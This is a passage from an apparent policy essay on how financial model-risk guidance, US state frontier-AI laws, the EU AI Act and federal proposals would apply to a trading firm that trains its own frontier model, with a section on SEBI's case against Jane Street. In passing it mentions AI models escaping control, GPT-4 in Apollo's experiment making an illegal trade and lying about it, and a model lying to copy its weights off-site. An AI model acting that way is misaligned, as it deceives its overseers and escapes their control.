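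The guidance also excludes simple software that only follows fixed rules from its definition of a model, unless those rules are based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It probably wouldn't have covered Power Peg, the old code that ruined Knight Capital. A bank has to catch that kind of fault through its ordinary software checks.

The British equivalent, supervisory statement SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and a few large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one and includes systems with qualitative outputs, so a language model could well qualify. Each bank is also expected to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. The Financial Conduct Authority, a different regulator, supervises proprietary trading firms such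 as XTX, and SS1/23 doesn't apply to them.

### Three state laws on frontier models

The rules most likely to reach the invented firm come from American states and don't concern finance. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The same definitions appear almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

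These definitions exclude ordinary trading models. A network that turns exchange messages into price forecasts isn't designed for general output, so Hudson River Trading could use 10²⁷ FLOP to train one without coming under any of the three laws. The laws also don't seem to cover a firm that only rents Claude or adapts a downloaded model, unless the firm itself uses that much computation.

The invented firm's model only just qualifies. The threshold is *more than* 10²⁶, so a run of exactly that size would fall short, but later fine-tuning counts towards the total, and a general-purpose model isn't much use without some.

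A firm could keep its training compute just below the threshold and still have a very good model. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the threshold amount, and OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 with about a fifth. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold so far, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027.

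None of the three laws exempts financial firms. New York's exempts only universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. All three put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a big trading firm easily exceeds the threshold, while a young AI lab might not.

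Keeping the model inside the firm avoids only some of the duties. All three laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so the invented firm would never have to publish one. But it would still have to put a safety framework on its website covering the security of the model's weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model gets around the firm's oversight. It would also have to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months.

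So a trading firm that obeyed these laws couldn't keep its lead secret. It could remove trade secrets from the framework, but publishing the framework would still reveal that it had a frontier model. From January 2027, large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

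Location also matters. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The invented firm trains its model in Texas, but its staff use it in New York, so the law applies. Illinois uses the same wording for its disclosure statement, which could matter to Jump Trading and DRW, both headquartered in Chicago. California's law has no such clause. Crowell argues that all three laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use. Nobody outside the firm can use its model, so if the firm had no staff in California, it might persuade a court that California's law didn't apply.

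| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time allowed to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Its own protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

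New York's final act leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections that legislators had considered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require. This doesn't show that the model is safe, because a firm could comply fully with a weak framework.

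### Market crashes and the definition of catastrophe

The three laws cover catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision.

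Each law also excludes any fall in the value of equity. If the invented firm's agent caused a crash in which shareholders lost $50 billion, none of that would count towards the $1 billion. Losses on bonds or oil futures might count, since the exclusion covers only equity, but only if the agent caused them in one of the listed ways. Market manipulation isn't on the list, though prosecutors might be able to treat some of it as theft by false pretences.

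The exclusion is reasonable in a law about weapons and runaway systems, because share prices fall by billions of dollars on ordinary days. But it means the laws would do little about the harm a trading firm is most likely to cause.

These laws also cover only some kinds of deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the invented firm's model made an illegal trade and lied about it, as GPT-4 did in Apollo's experiment, the firm probably wouldn't have to report it under any of these laws. The firm probably would have to report a model that lied to copy its own weights to an outside server.

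### How the states would find out

A firm that ignored the laws might get away with it for some time. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The state laws have no comparable way to check who has trained what. For example, they don't require cloud companies to report customers with unusually large jobs.

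An employee could tell the authorities, and the laws in California and Illinois forbid a developer to punish employees for doing so if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An AI lab has many such people, but a trading firm that had never set up a safety team might have none. Other staff would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws, which may be harder to apply to a danger that isn't clearly illegal.

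The fines are also very small relative to these firms' revenue. Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 averaged about $75,000 a minute, or $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. In New York, a firm that failed to file its disclosure statement could owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its share of the cost of administering the law. A trading firm offers a new machine learning PhD more than that. A large firm would worry more about its reputation and how its other regulators would react to the violation.

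The office that administers New York's RAISE Act is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Most proprietary trading firms don't need a licence from the department, but its staff know the industry, so they may be quicker than California's emergency services office to ask how a trading firm is using a hundred thousand GPUs.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under its AI Act, the regulator presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide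 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Jane Street, 3% of trading revenue in 2025 would be about $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum fine.

It's less clear whether the invented firm would be a provider. A company becomes one by placing a model on the EU market, which normally means supplying it to somebody there for distribution or use. The Act's preamble says the duties shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If the firm relied on the first statement, the Commission would cite the second. A preamble can guide judges but doesn't create duties by itself.

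The firm's best defence would be that it has no customers and that nobody in the EU uses the model. If staff in Amsterdam used the model to help quote prices to pension funds, that defence would be much weaker. The Commission could then argue that the model was essential to a service for third parties, and that the firm had therefore placed it on the market.

The EU AI Act has no general exemption for financial firms, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading. The list does cover other financial uses, including judging whether people are creditworthy and pricing their life or health insurance.

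### Federal promises and bills

No federal law resembles those in the three states. In September 2026 President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of the six is a financial firm. Jane Street owns shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic's commitments don't bind its shareholders.

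*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three larger proposals by members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The invented firm doesn't plan to release its model, so it wouldn't need that approval.

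The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, looks more useful for this case. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, which can happen without a model being released. But a trading firm doesn't think of itself as an AI company, so a court might have to decide whether it was one unless Congress defined developers by what they train, as the states do. The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so New York's rules on internal use would survive.

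### What Indian regulators learned from trading records

Financial regulators can see a firm's trades in great detail and can infer a lot from them, as India's case against Jane Street shows. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, and temporarily barred it from the market.

SEBI's main example is Jane Street's trading on 17 January 2024. According to SEBI's order, the firm bought about ₹43.7 billion ($530 million) of bank shares and futures that morning, which pushed the index up. At the same time it used options to bet more than seven times as much on a fall. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. By SEBI's calculation, the firm lost about $7 million on the shares and futures but made about $88 million on the options.

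Jane Street told an appeals tribunal in October 2026 that it had not manipulated the market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It has described the trades as ordinary arbitrage. The firm says that the options implied a higher index than the shares did, so it sold the index through options and bought the shares, and that these trades brought the two prices together.

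The records partly support both accounts. In a pure arbitrage, the two positions should be about the same size, so that gains on one cancel losses on the other. The sevenfold difference is strong evidence that Jane Street was also betting on a fall, but it doesn't prove that the firm bought the shares to make that bet profitable. To show that, SEBI needs evidence of the firm's purpose, because a buy order looks the same whatever the reason for it.

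People who had the records also disagreed about what they showed. Jane Street told the tribunal that surveillance reports by India's National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). SEBI began to look into the trades in 2024 because of newspaper coverage, not the records. The newspapers were covering a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused two former traders and their new employer, Millennium, of stealing a valuable strategy for Indian options. If Jane Street hadn't sued, SEBI might have taken much longer to notice the trades.

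More than a year after SEBI's accusation, the two sides were still arguing about documents. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the firm wanted complete order logs, with times, prices, quantities and the traders on the other side. SEBI replied that it had already handed over everything it had relied on, and that the other traders' names were irrelevant because it didn't accuse anyone of colluding with Jane Street. According to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026), SEBI also called the amount of data requested "absurd" and accused the firm of trying to delay the investigation. On 21 October the tribunal finished hearing these arguments and reserved its decision. SEBI described the case as still at the investigative stage. Jane Street had regained access to the market by putting the alleged gains of ₹48.4 billion (about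 $565 million) into escrow.

In one hearing, SEBI argued that Jane Street should explain its trading instead of asking for more documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). This shows that SEBI's data did not explain the reasons for the trades. A firm's staff can give those reasons if people designed the strategy. If a neural network found it by trial and error, the staff might know only that it made money.

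That would also be a legal problem, because American prosecutors generally have to prove that somebody intended to manipulate the market, and nobody may have. Manipulation is easier to prove under EU law, where a trade can count as manipulation if it gives a misleading signal about the price, whatever the trader intended. European firms also have to report which algorithm made a decision, but only by an identifying code, which doesn't show what the algorithm has learned.

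A general-purpose model leaves even less evidence. If the invented firm's model proposed a strategy and a trader carried it out, the records would contain only the trader's orders. SEBI could reconstruct one day's trades almost minute by minute, but it couldn't have learned from the same data whether Jane Street had a frontier model.

### Recommendations and objections

The main international bodies want regulators to collect more information before writing many new rules. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2024. The FSB was most concerned about firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers, traders acting alike, cyberattacks, and models that are hard to check. It recommended that authorities close gaps in their data on how firms use AI, assess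 whether their current rules are adequate, and improve their own technical skills.

If authorities only surveyed banks about which outside suppliers they use, they would miss the hypothetical trading firm, which isn't a bank and built its own model.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) goes further on trading firms. Its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* recommends that regulators require large traders outside the banking system to identify themselves and disclose relevant information about their use of AI. It also recommends that exchanges review their trading pauses, and that clearing houses review how much collateral they demand, in case AI makes prices move faster. Of all these proposals, the IMF's disclosure requirement is the most likely to bring the invented model to a financial regulator's attention, if its questions cover research and software as well as trading.

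In *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee shares its member Jonathan Hall's worry that trading systems might learn to make crises worse. For now, the committee mainly proposes monitoring, through surveys, meetings with firms and supervision, to find out whether stronger measures are needed. Monitoring is a sensible start when nobody has seen such a system in a real market. But a survey every year or two is slow compared with how fast AI is improving, and a firm can report that its system tends to make crises worse only if it has looked for that tendency.

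Trading firms and their trade groups, such as FIA, usually say that existing rules already apply to AI. Those rules largely cover orders, but not other kinds of harm. The firms also complain that definitions of AI are so broad that they would cover a linear regression. That complaint has some merit, since it has proved hard to decide which models to count in surveys. The state laws largely avoid this problem by defining a frontier model by how much computation went into it and how general its output is.

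The objection that has mattered most is that such rules would threaten firms' secrets. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, proposed Regulation AT, which would have made many proprietary trading firms register and keep their source code where the regulator could inspect it without a subpoena. Firms replied that their code was their most valuable property and that a government agency might leak it or lose it to hackers. The regulator softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020. It instead adopted three broad principles that apply to exchanges, not trading firms.

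The firms had a good point about theft. An inspector would also learn even less from source code today than in 2015, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. Running the model through a stress test like the one Hall proposes would be more informative.

Firms would probably resist that as well, to keep their forecasts private. The audits in Illinois suggest a compromise. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. A financial regulator could test a trading firm's models on the same terms and leave with only the results.
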